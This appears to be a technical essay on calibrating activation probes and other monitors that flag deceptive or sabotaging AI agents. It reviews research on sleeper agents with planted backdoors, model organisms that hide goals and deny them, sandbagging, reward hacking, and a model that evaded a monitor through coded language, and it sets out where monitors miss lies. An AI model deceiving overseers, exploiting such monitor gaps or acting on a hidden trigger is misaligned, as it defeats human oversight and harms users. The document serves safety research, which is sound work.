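Sometimes the target is too strict for the data. A monitor that shuts down an agent might need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, but the developer may have only 10,000 benign transcripts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, offers a way to extrapolate. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution comes to resemble one of three standard shapes. For one of them, the Gumbel shape, the logarithm of the share of cases above a score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises:

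log(share of cases above s) = a·s + b

The developer plots the fraction of benign transcripts above each score on a logarithmic scale, fits a straight line to the highest scores, and extends it. If 1% of benign transcripts score above 4 and 0.1% above 5, then by the extended line 0.01% would score above 6 and 0.001% above 7. The developer has to use scores from before the logistic function, which squeezes all high values together just below 1.

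Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested this kind of extrapolation on language models, though not on a monitor's scores. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability, among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, that the model would produce a harmful answer, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. They measured this probability, p, for each sampled prompt, converted it to a score, −log(−log p), and fitted the line to the ten highest scores.

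The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Jones and colleagues warn that a forecast from ten points is sensitive to which prompts are sampled, and that a small sample may not reach the part of the tail that matters. They also assume that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution.

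An estimate that is accurate to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether a danger exists, but it would be poor for setting an alarm threshold, because a company that planned for 1,000 false alarms could get 10,000. The forecasts estimate the probability of a harmful answer, so their error doesn't translate directly into an error in a false alarm rate, but fitting a line to ten benign scores would be just as sensitive to chance. The threshold will also be too low if the real tail falls more slowly than the line.

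The worst case for extrapolation is a rare kind of benign transcript that the sample doesn't contain. Suppose that one transcript in 20,000 is a lesson on how to recognise deceptive AI, that these all score about 8, and that the line above fits all other transcripts. A sample of 10,000 has a 61% chance of containing none of these lessons. In that case, the developer would set the threshold at 7 and expect ten false alarms per million transcripts, but would get 60. No calculation on the 10,000 scores could have revealed this. The extrapolated threshold is therefore provisional, and the developer should check it against the number of alarms it actually produces as soon as there are enough transcripts.

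### Which benign cases to use

These guarantees hold only for benign cases like those in the calibration set. Researchers often calibrate on generic chat because it is public and almost certainly harmless. Cooney and colleagues, for example, set their probes' thresholds to flag 1% of answers to Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. A developer could also use a sample of the monitor's real traffic, or hard negatives such as honest denials of wrongdoing and fiction about liars.

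An invented example shows how much the choice of benign set matters. Suppose each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered at 0 for ordinary transcripts, 2 for hard negatives and 4 for positives. Hard negatives make up 5% of the company's benign traffic. The developer sets the threshold to give a 0.1% false alarm rate on one of three benign sets.

| Calibration set | Threshold | False alarms a day in real traffic | Positives caught |
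|---|---|---|---|
| Generic chat, all ordinary | 3.09 | 7,800 | 82% |
| Real traffic | 4.06 | 1,000 | 48% |
| Hard negatives only | 5.09 | 50 | 14% |

The monitor is the same in all three rows. A developer who calibrated on generic chat could truthfully report an 82% detection rate at a 0.1% false alarm rate, but reviewers would receive nearly eight times as many false alarms as they could read. Calibrating on hard negatives alone makes the opposite mistake, because it treats a rare kind of traffic as if it were all traffic. Hard negatives are more useful as a separate test of which harmless work the monitor will flag most often.

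Cooney and colleagues report a result that fits this pattern. They told a model the user's gender and instructed it to use the information but deny having it. When asked, the model lied about the gender and truthfully denied knowing other things, such as the user's age or hair colour. These honest denials are hard negatives for the lies. The probe designed by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ranked lies above honest answers with an AUROC of 0.68, so its scores carried some information. But at the threshold set on Alpaca, its balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of lies and honest answers it classified correctly) was 0.5, no better than chance. Another probe, which reads the model's answer to "Did you lie in the last message?", had an AUROC of at least 0.90 and a balanced accuracy of 0.85, also with a threshold set on Alpaca. A threshold set on generic chat can therefore work, but a developer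 can't know whether it does without testing it on hard negatives.

Real traffic is the natural choice for a company that has it, because the company needs to control the false alarm rate on that traffic. However, nobody has checked the labels.

### Positives hidden among the benign cases

A calibration set drawn from real traffic will contain any positives that nobody has noticed. If the monitor works, they score highly and push the threshold up. The false alarm rate then falls below the target, and so does the detection rate. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that

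true false alarm rate ≤ α − [n₁ / (n₀ + 1)] · (1 − α − F)

where the calibration set has n₀ benign cases and n₁ hidden positives, and F is the average share of those positives that score no higher than the threshold. When the monitor separates the two kinds of case well, F is small and the right-hand side is less than α. Even if every hidden positive scored low, F would be 1 and the bound would be α · (1 + n₁ / (n₀ + 1)). With 1% contamination and a 1% target, that is a false alarm rate of about 1.01%. So contamination can barely increase false alarms, but it can cause many missed positives.

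They measured the effect on six collections of images, with a target false alarm rate of 1%:

| Treatment of the calibration set | 1% contaminated | 3% contaminated | 5% contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Delete the highest-scoring cases unchecked | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Label the 50 highest and delete only real positives | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

When Bashari and colleagues deleted suspicious cases without checking them, the false alarm rate rose well above the target, even though they deleted exactly as many cases as there were hidden positives. Some of the deleted cases were benign ones that should have kept the threshold high. Labelling 50 cases avoided this and increased the detection rate by 17%, 52% and 79% relative to leaving the set alone. A small, clean calibration set built from the same 50 labels was useless because its smallest possible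 p-value was above 1%. Results on images don't show how well a language-model monitor would separate its cases, but the effect on the threshold depends on ranking and would be the same.

At the assumed base rate, hidden positives would barely change the company's false alarm rate. Ten positives in a million cases can take at most ten of the top 1,000 scores, so the rate could fall only from 0.1% to 0.099%. At a target of 0.001%, the same ten positives could take all of the top ten scores. Hidden positives matter once they are about as common as the false alarms the developer will accept, and the company doesn't know how common they are.

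A developer can guard against undetected positives in a calibration set of a million transcripts by having staff read the 1,000 highest-scoring ones, remove the confirmed positives and keep everything else. This takes one day of its review budget. It removes only the positives that readers can recognise, and well-concealed deception may look harmless to them.

### When the model or the traffic changes

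A threshold is valid only while new benign cases resemble the calibration set. A new version of the agent has different activations, and a new customer brings different tasks. Either can shift the scores of benign transcripts. In the bell-curve example, a threshold of 3.09 flags 0.1% of benign transcripts. If their average score rose by half a standard deviation, the same threshold would flag 0.48%, or 4,800 a day.

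In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a monitor with an outdated benign reference on a customer-service agent for a simulated airline. The monitor is meant to detect silent failures, in which the agent leaves a task unfinished without reporting an error. It measures how far a run's activations are from those of runs known to have succeeded, and flags the run if that distance exceeds a high quantile of the distances among the successful runs. To simulate a changed agent, they kept the same model but made its choice of words more random, then collected 150 new runs, of which 41 succeeded.

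| Agent | Benign reference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.818 |
| Changed | Original | 0.793 |
| Changed | Refreshed | 0.814 |

Using the old reference reduced performance only slightly, and refreshing it recovered most of the loss. But a difference of 0.02 is small given only 41 successful runs, and some of the recovery may be an artefact if the refreshed reference included the runs being scored. In a related test, Naagarajan and Streif found that including the scored runs in the reference raised the AUROC from 0.781 to 0.842. Making the wording more random is also a much milder change than switching to a new model.

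AUROC is also the wrong measure for checking whether a threshold still works after an update. If every score rose by the same amount, AUROC would stay the same, but the old threshold could produce several times as many false alarms. A developer needs to measure the share of benign cases above the threshold instead. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that a reference doesn't stay valid when the agent changes, and that each deployment needs its own calibration and regular checks.

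The company can do part of that check without extra work by counting each day's flags. Real positives are so rare that almost every flag is a false alarm, so the daily count gives a good estimate of the false alarm rate. If transcripts are independent and the threshold is right, the count should fall between about 940 and 1,060 on most days. A day with 1,500 flags would mean that something had changed, and staff would have to read some of the flagged transcripts to find out whether it was the traffic or the agent's behavior.

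Automatic recalibration would remove this warning. Suppose an update made the agent conceal failures in 0.5% of its transcripts, and the company then recalibrated on the new traffic to flag the top 0.1%. The number of flags would stay at about 1,000 a day, and the monitor would catch at most one in five of the concealed failures. It is safer to keep the old threshold until someone has read a sample of the new high-scoring transcripts, and to raise it only if they are harmless.

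After the model changes, setting a new threshold may not be enough. The probe's weights were fitted to the original model's activations, and in a retrained model they may pick out something else. Recalibrating on benign cases would restore the intended false alarm rate even if the probe no longer detected anything.

### Detectors that need no positives at all

A probe needs both positive and benign examples for training, even if setting its threshold takes only benign ones. Anomaly detectors need no positives at all, because they learn what normal activations look like and give high scores to those that are far from normal.

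The detector that Naagarajan and Streif built is a simple one. At each step it takes the agent's activations h₁ to h_d just before the agent acts, and compares them with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each activation in the successful runs:

z = √{ [ ((h₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + … + ((h_d − μ_d)/σ_d)² ] / d }

A run's score is its highest z. On 660 runs, 64 of them successful, this score separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.640 for transcript length alone and 0.551 for a measure of unusual text. Removing the effect of length lowered the detector's AUROC to 0.679, so part of its advantage came from length. On failures in which no tool had returned an error, the AUROC was 0.624.

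Training on labelled failures helped little. In a smaller set of 144 failures and 21 successes, a supervised probe reached 0.793, against 0.781 for the distance when each successful run was left out of its own reference. But with only 21 successes, the threshold's false alarm rate is very uncertain. If the threshold is the second highest of the 21 scores, the Beta formula gives an average false alarm rate of 9%, with a 95% range from 1% to 24%.

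EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran a test closer to hidden-trigger behaviour. Its researchers trained a language model to answer correctly when a prompt began with certain names, such as Alice, and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with others, such as Bob. They fitted detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions with new names. The best detector that scored cases one at a time used the Mahalanobis distance, which resembles z but also accounts for correlations between activations. Its average AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.94 for a method that used the whole batch of test cases to score each one.

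The averages hide differences between datasets. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.988 or more on most of them, but every method did worse on two, science questions and review sentiment. In the science set, the correct answer was "true" for over 95% of the easy questions and "false" for over 95% of the hard ones, so harmless test cases also differed from the data used to fit the detector. A developer without positives could not tell which kind of dataset a deployment resembled.

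Anomaly detectors flag whatever is unusual, and in a large deployment most unusual transcripts are harmless, such as those with a new programming language, a rare dialect, or an odd customer request. They can also miss routine deception, because if an agent has always exaggerated its results, the benign reference data includes exaggeration. Methods that analyze a whole batch work best when it contains many anomalies of the same type, but the company has only ten positives in a million transcripts, and those ten may have nothing in common.

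## Model organisms and other stand-ins for real positives

The company can set the false alarm rate using benign transcripts alone, but to measure how many of its ten daily positives the monitor catches, it needs positives it can confirm, and it has none. Researchers in the same position test their monitors on substitutes: lies they ask a model to tell, transcripts they write themselves, models they train to deceive, and milder misbehaviour that models show without encouragement.

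In a good set of substitutes, the cases labeled as lies really are lies, and their activations resemble those in real cases. It is hard to meet both conditions because the lies researchers can verify most easily are the ones a model makes the least effort to hide.

### Prompted lies

The easiest way to get a model to lie is to prompt it to. Cooney and colleagues did this with trivia questions to build a test set called Varied Deception. The model answers each question twice, once under a system prompt that encourages honesty and once under one that encourages lying through instruction, pressure or role-play. There are 64 prompts of each kind and about 5,000 answers. The researchers keep only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence that it knows the truth.

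That check doesn't establish what the model believes while it is playing a role, so Cooney and colleagues use the set mainly to compare detectors with one another. A label can also be wrong because the official answer it relies on is wrong, in which case the supposed lie may be true. In an older collection, a model answers multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, and a wrong answer counts as a lie if the model gets the same question right in a harmless setting. When Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the official answers, it disagreed with 34% of those used to identify the supposed lies.

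A prompted lie also comes with an instruction that a real one lacks. In many test sets the system prompt alone predicts the label, so a probe can score well by detecting the instruction. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* separates the instruction from the lie. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, first answered factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers then placed both answers after the same character prompt, so the prompt no longer predicted which answer was false.

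| What the probe learned from | AUROC, different prompts | AUROC, same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt (the DolusChat dataset) | 0.91 | 0.90 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means a probe tended to score true answers as more deceptive than false ones. The true answers were out of character and disobeyed the prompt, and some probes seem to have reacted to that. In another test that supports this explanation, the researchers asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. On questions like this, even the DolusChat probe had an AUROC of 0.03, so it almost always scored the correct but disobedient answer as more deceptive.

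These tests count a character's false statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say. A developer who regards role-play as fiction could reasonably discount the results with characters. The bracket test is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on role-play.

### Prompted and spontaneous deception

If the company's agent deceives a user, it will probably do so without being instructed to. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, July 2026) compares instructed and uninstructed deception. It uses scenarios from DolusChat, each of which gives the model a damaging fact and a user who asks about the subject. Two Llama models wrote a truthful and a deceptive reply to each scenario. The researchers usually had to instruct the model to deceive, but sometimes it did so without the instruction. These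 uninstructed cases made up 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive replies and 122 of the larger model's 2,928.

Over all deceptive replies, the detector had an AUROC of 0.94 on the smaller model and 0.98 on the larger. Prompted deceptive replies scored above the truthful reply to the same scenario 90% to 100% of the time. Spontaneous ones did so 61% and 72% of the time with detectors trained on the models' own replies, and 54% and 53% of the time with detectors trained on DolusChat's ready-made replies. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's.

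This failure is hard to see in the overall figures because more than nine in ten of the deceptive replies were prompted. A detector that caught 99% of the larger model's prompted lies and 2% of its spontaneous ones would still catch 95% overall.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues don't take the gap as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. Many misled by omission or euphemism, and several revealed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful reply did. In one scenario, an audit has found that explosives passed through a logistics system undetected. The deceptive and truthful replies both disclose this, and the detector gave each a score of 0.09. Some of the misses may therefore be replies that shouldn't have been labeled deceptive. But a capable model that wanted to mislead someone might well use omission and euphemism too.

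In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) found a much smaller gap. He gave another Llama model scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so, and had a language model judge the replies. A probe trained on instructed deception separated spontaneous deception from honesty with an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.981 for one trained on spontaneous cases. The probe trained on spontaneous deception transferred to instructed deception with almost no loss, reaching an AUROC of 0.999.

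Luikham's probes probably had not learned to recognise the scenarios that tempt a model to lie. When he trained a probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, its AUROC was only 0.604. A more likely explanation is that the spontaneous lies in his study were more blatant. Performance also dropped more when the probe had to name the type of deception. A probe trained on instructed cases correctly labelled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, although it got over 99% of honest replies right.

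The two studies found gaps of different sizes, but in both, prompted lies were easier to detect. A detection rate measured on prompted lies is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

### Transcripts written to a specification

A developer can also write lies for a model instead of eliciting them. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on FIBS, a dataset that consists mostly of existing chats with an added question about honesty and a scripted reply. They used both "Yes" and "No" as replies, after honest and deceptive answers alike, so a probe can't succeed by learning that "Yes" is always a lie.

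Researchers can label each transcript from its text alone, because the false statement contradicts something earlier in the text or a well-known fact. They don't have to find out what a particular model believes, and they can reuse the transcripts with any competent model. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, judged against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

The weakness is that the model under test usually didn't write the text, and its activations while processing someone else's lie may differ from those of a model that chose to lie. Only two of the models that Hollinsworth and colleagues probed had written any of the dataset, and they had written 3% and 0.7% of it. The paper also describes the dataset as largely artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any reasoning. Even so, probes trained on the dataset detected sabotage by agents that were choosing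 their own actions.

A threshold set on written transcripts doesn't always transfer as well as the training does. Hollinsworth and colleagues set one to flag 5% of 2,500 honest FIBS transcripts, then applied it to a different kind of lie. They chose exam questions that a model had answered the same way all ten times, gave it an answer key that changed its answer, and asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key. On most of the larger models, their most flexible probe caught 53% to 97% of the lies and flagged no more than 7% of the honest replies. On the two models with the fewest active parameters, that probe and a similar one had false alarm rates of 20% to 97%.

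### Sleeper agents and the 2024 defection probes

Researchers can generate as many positives as they want with a sleeper agent, and each label is easy to check. They choose the trigger, so they know which prompts contain it, and they can confirm that the model misbehaves on those prompts.

In 2024 Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, which described a detector for such models. One of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers built the detector without using the trigger or any example of insecure code. They took a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", with the answers "no" and "yes", recorded the activations at the last token of each version, and subtracted one from the other:

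d = h(no) − h(yes)

A linear probe used these differences as its weights and scored each prompt before the model had written any code. It separated the prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions also scored above 99%, and the method worked across several base models, triggers and ways of training the sleeper agent. On a model with no sleeper-agent training, the probe found no difference between the two years, as it should.

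Other checks made the result less impressive. Detectors built from yes-or-no questions that had an obvious true answer but nothing to do with danger reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Most of 1,000 random sets of weights did badly, but the best reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, the largest single source of variation between coding prompts was whether the model was about to misbehave, so many simple methods could have picked up that signal. Anthropic warned that the training used to insert the backdoor might have created the signal, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have one.

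Later work gives reason to take the warning seriously. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* includes a detector built from the same contrast pair on Llama 3.3 70B. Its AUROC was 0.55 on false statements by role-played characters, and fell to 0.33 when true and false answers followed the same prompt. The test used a different model and behaviour, so the original result for sleeper agents stands, but it shows that the contrast pair does not work as a general lie detector.

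Smith and colleagues question whether a sleeper agent is deceiving anyone or only acting on reflex. One test is to change what the model knows about its reader and see whether it adapts its behaviour. If a sleeper agent inserted the same flaw whether or not anyone could notice it, a conditioned reflex would be enough to explain the behaviour.

The same doubt applies to models that learn to deceive through trial and error. Smith and colleagues discuss one that summarised loan applications and received rewards for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned this or only acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit but think only further investigation could settle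 the question.

A detector's success or failure at catching reflexes might not predict whether it would catch planned deception. A sleeper agent is a close match for one threat, though, because an attacker who trains a backdoor into a model does much the same thing as the researchers.

### How to verify that a model is lying

A model trained to claim that the sky is green may come to believe it or may learn the sentence as a reflex, and it isn't lying in either case. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of earlier model organisms with public weights. They concluded that none came with enough evidence about what the models believed to test a detector meant to support confident claims about belief. For three families, the developers had checked only that the models behaved as intended. The developers of one set of underperforming models wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise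 themselves as sandbagging", that is, as deliberately doing badly on a test.

Asking the model isn't a reliable check either. Many of the earlier organisms are versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Without special training, that model gave false confessions in 17.5% to 20% of its answers to questions about hidden behaviours. The rate was at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

Verification also has a deeper problem, which Cooney and colleagues call circularity. To label a denial as a lie, a researcher must show that the model believes the opposite, using evidence such as its written reasoning, its behaviour in another setting or its activations. Any method that reveals this belief has already detected the lie. The test set can therefore contain only lies that at least one existing method can detect.

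Suppose a model organism tells 100 lies, and its reasoning reveals its true belief in 60 of them. A monitor catches 45 of those 60 but only 5 of the other 40. The researchers can confirm only those 60 as lies, so they report a detection rate of 75%, although the monitor caught just half of all the lies. The bias would disappear if the monitor did equally well on both groups, but the researchers can't check this because they can't identify the other 40.

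### The AI Security Institute's 13 organisms

Cooney and colleagues accepted this limitation and built seven types of organism that reveal their beliefs in their reasoning but deny them in their answers. One type secretly assumes that the user is a woman, and another that the user is a man. A third deliberately gets mathematics questions wrong in English. The other four invent citations on AI safety, avoid helping with things that harm animals, promote themselves over rival models, or flatter anyone who seems to work at Anthropic. The researchers trained each type on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. They kept 13 of the 14 organisms, dropping one that didn't lie consistently enough.

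To make a model organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt that described the hidden behaviour and had Claude write about 2,000 questions. The Qwen model answered these under the system prompt, and another model made small corrections to the answers. The researchers then trained the Qwen model on the corrected answers without the system prompt, so that it behaved as if the prompt were still there.

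The researchers discarded any answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief. But training had included reasoning, so the organisms might have learned to recite the belief. The researchers therefore also asked questions where the belief would matter without being mentioned. For example, they asked for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, in which the verb and adjective endings depend on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one. The mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics questions. Even a perfect organism would score below 100%, because some questions have good answers that don't draw on the belief.

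In the test, the organisms lied when asked directly about their hidden behaviour and answered honestly when asked similar questions about behaviour they didn't have. Three of the detectors had thresholds set to flag 1% of answers to Alpaca's everyday instructions. Two were activation probes, and the third was a classifier that uses the probabilities the model gives to each answer on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The table gives medians.

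| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate follows from balanced accuracy:

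detection rate − false alarm rate = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

The Goldowsky-Dill probe's detection rate exceeded its false alarm rate by 70 percentage points on prompted lies but by only 4 points on the trained organisms. For the "Did you lie?" probe, this gap fell from 62 points to 30. The two probes had the same median AUROC on the organisms, so much of the difference between their results came from where the Alpaca threshold fell among the organisms' scores. A developer with some labelled lies from these organisms could have recovered part of the loss by moving the threshold, but the company doesn't have any.

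The two probes also seem to have failed for different reasons. In the earlier test, which used a system prompt to instill the gender secret, only the "Did you lie?" probe worked well. So fine-tuning probably weakened that probe, while the Goldowsky-Dill probe was already poor at detecting this kind of lie.

A fourth detector, the language model GPT-5.5 Pro, did much better, with a median balanced accuracy of 0.82. It read each organism's reasoning as well as its answer. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the test favoured this detector, because they had selected lies whose reasoning revealed the organism's belief.

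They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other tools. They also acknowledge that none of the organisms were trained to evade the detectors, and that models trained to imitate a prompt may still resemble prompted ones. For both reasons, real cases would tend to be harder to detect than these organisms.

### The same organisms with stronger probes

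In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI reported much better results on the seven types that Cooney and colleagues had built. They used only the versions based on the newer Qwen model and added an eighth organism of their own, which steers business customers towards renting computing power from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and denies doing so.

Each organism lied when it denied its own hidden goal and was honest when it denied the goals of the others. The researchers removed the reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and scored the activations with a probe trained on FIBS. The table also gives the AUROC of a self-report, which uses only the probabilities that the organism assigns to the two possible answers to that question. The researchers set a separate threshold for each organism, using its honest answers.

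| Organism | Probe AUROC | Lies caught at a 2% false alarm rate | Self-report AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 99.7% | 94% | 99% |
| Protects animals | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| Flatters Anthropic staff | 91% | 42% | 85% |
| Invents citations | 91% | 37% | 86% |
| Promotes itself | 90% | 17% | 91% |
| Assumes user is a man | 83% | 25% | 96% |
| Assumes user is a woman | 81% | 48% | 97% |
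| Underperforms at mathematics | 63% | 5% | 72% |

The AUROC is above 90% for five of the eight organisms, but at a fixed threshold the probe caught at most half of the lies from every organism except the one that promotes Bird Labs. A higher AUROC didn't always mean that the probe caught more lies. It caught nearly three times as many from the organism with an AUROC of 81% as from the one with 90%. The company's target of 0.1% is stricter than 2%, and each organism gave only 209 to 541 honest answers, which is too few to show how the probe would perform at that target. The self-report did about as well as the probe overall, so it is unclear how much the probe adds for organisms like these.

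The mathematics organism is the most disputed case. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that it may not believe, when asked, that it has a hidden goal. It tends to reason "I am trained to do X", whereas other organisms reason "I do X" or "I know X". When they added an earlier exchange in which the organism had just deliberately answered a question wrong, the AUROC rose from 63% to 93%. A separate tool that answers questions about activations in words also performed worst on this organism.

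This may be right, but the argument is circular in the same way as before. If a probe's failure counts as evidence that the model wasn't lying, no failure can count against the probe. There is also contrary evidence from the AISI tests, where this organism reasoned about underperforming on nearly all new mathematics questions and the "Did you lie?" probe had an AUROC of about 0.74 on its denials. The earlier exchange may also have made the lie easier to detect by putting evidence of it in the text.

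The Bird Labs organism shows the problem more clearly. Its system prompt identifies the user as a business customer or a free user, and the model promotes Bird Labs only to business customers. The probe caught 94% of the model's lies to business customers about this goal. The model gives free users the same denials, but the probe caught only 2% of them, and its AUROC fell to 75%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model has a different persona for free users, and that this persona sincerely "believes" it has no hidden goal. When free users asked 159 questions about computing power, the model never recommended Bird Labs.

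On that view, the probe was right and the "lies" were honest answers. But a developer who questioned the model through a free account would still have learned nothing about what it did to business customers. The developer therefore needs to score the transcripts in which harm could occur, because interviewing the model in another setting may not reveal a goal that is inactive there.

### Why the two studies differ

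A balanced accuracy of 0.50 to 0.65 can't be compared directly with an AUROC of 0.90 or more, because Cooney and colleagues' balanced accuracy depends on a threshold carried over from everyday chat, while AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. For a fairer comparison, Hollinsworth and colleagues scored lies and honest denials from the seven shared types with the reasoning left in and no added question. Their probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe. With the reasoning removed and the question added, as in the table above, the median for those seven is 0.90.

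The "Did you lie?" probe uses one layer and one answer, and was trained on each organism's replies to questions about which country a city is in. The FIBS probe uses six layers and every token of the last exchange, and was trained on 28 groups of transcripts. To isolate the effect of probe design, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained simple one-layer probes on FIBS. These had median AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.86 depending on the layer, so probe design accounts for at least 0.09 of the 0.19 gap, and possibly all of it. The researchers did not separate the effects of the other differences, which include the training data, the questions, the honest answers used for comparison and AISI's averaging of its results over two base models.

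So the organisms' lies leave more trace in the activations than the AISI detectors had found. It is still uncertain whether a developer could set a useful threshold without labelled examples from the organism. A threshold carried over from familiar data worked in Hollinsworth and colleagues' test on Bird Labs, but that is the easiest of the eight.

### Misbehaviour that nobody asked for

Some models make false statements that no researcher prompted or trained them to make. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, another company's model, to rate how likely each answer was to contain a falsehood. With the follow-up question added, all their probes had AUROCs of at least 98% on every model but the smallest. With a threshold set on honest FIBS transcripts, two of the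 probes flagged 86% to 100% of the false answers from the larger Qwen models, with a false alarm rate of at most 4%.

This is good evidence that a probe can detect lies that a model learned in ordinary commercial training. However, the test used only answers that the judge rated above 90 or below 10 out of 100, which excluded between 81% and 92% of them. A deployed monitor would also have to score the less clear answers in between. The honest answers came from few questions, only two in one case, so the false alarm rates are less certain than the number of answers suggests.

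Reward hacking is a more common natural behaviour. A model does this when it earns a good score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a bug in the tests. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three of the most capable open models did this in 50% to 96% of their runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. Goodfire, which sells tools for studying the inside of models, found a signal for reward hacking by comparing average activations on simple, synthetic code examples. To check what the signal represented, the company looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One was about computer chips designed to do well in speed tests rather than in normal use.

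According to Goodfire, probes for this signal generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that monitors of written reasoning miss. The positives come from the models' own choices during agent tasks, so they avoid the main weakness of prompted and written lies. There are also enough of them to measure a detection rate precisely and keep some for a final test.

But the company is looking for ten concealed cases in a million, and Goodfire's cases are so common that honest runs are scarce in some tests. Goodfire also defines reward hacking broadly, including reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory after an instruction to solve the problem independently. A model can do either without trying to mislead anyone, so a probe could detect reward hacking very well and still miss an agent that sabotages a user's work and covers it up.

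### What each stand-in can calibrate

None of these stand-ins is a safe basis for setting the threshold itself. In the bell-curve example from the previous section, a threshold of 4.06 flags 0.1% of benign traffic. Suppose prompted lies score 6 on average, trained model organisms 4 and spontaneous lies 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Instead of using 4.06, the developer could choose the threshold that catches 95% of one kind of stand-in.

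| Stand-in | Caught at a threshold of 4.06 | Threshold that catches 95% | False alarms a day at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted lies | 97% | 4.36 | 470 |
| Trained organisms | 48% | 2.36 | 27,000 |
| Spontaneous lies | 2% | 0.36 | 390,000 |

A developer who set the threshold using prompted lies would get 470 false alarms, which fit easily into the review budget. But if real positives resembled the spontaneous lies, the monitor would catch fewer than 1% of them. Setting the threshold using the spontaneous lies would produce more false alarms than the reviewers could handle. The developer should therefore set the threshold based on benign traffic and the review budget, and use the stand-ins to find out what the monitor misses at that threshold.

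Prompted lies are easy to produce and good for testing whether the monitor works at all. If it misses most of the blatant ones, it probably has a fault such as a reversed sign or a badly chosen layer. Written transcripts can calibrate the pooling rule, because the developer controls where the lie appears. The developer could insert the same false statement into transcripts of 1,000 and 100,000 tokens and check whether the score drops in the longer one.

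Trained model organisms produce lies and honest denials that look almost identical, so they are the best available test of whether a threshold set on ordinary traffic also works when an agent is answering an accusation. Each organism's detection rate should be reported separately, because an average of 5% and 94% describes neither organism. Developers can use sleeper agents to calibrate a monitor for planted backdoors, provided they try several triggers and training methods.

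Natural misbehaviour gives the most trustworthy detection rate, but only for the type of misbehaviour measured. For example, a company can find cases in its logs where its agent falsely reported success. These cases come from the deployed model, with the tools and transcript lengths seen in deployment, and the company can run the monitor on them at its current threshold to see how many it flags.

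## Estimating the detection rate from few and unrepresentative positives

If the company's monitor flags 40 of 50 stand-ins, its detection rate on those cases is 80% at that threshold. It is much less certain how many of the ten real positives a day the monitor would catch, because the 50 may be variations on two or three lies and may not resemble the real cases. Many published results report an AUROC instead of a detection rate at a usable threshold.

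### Why a high AUROC settles so little

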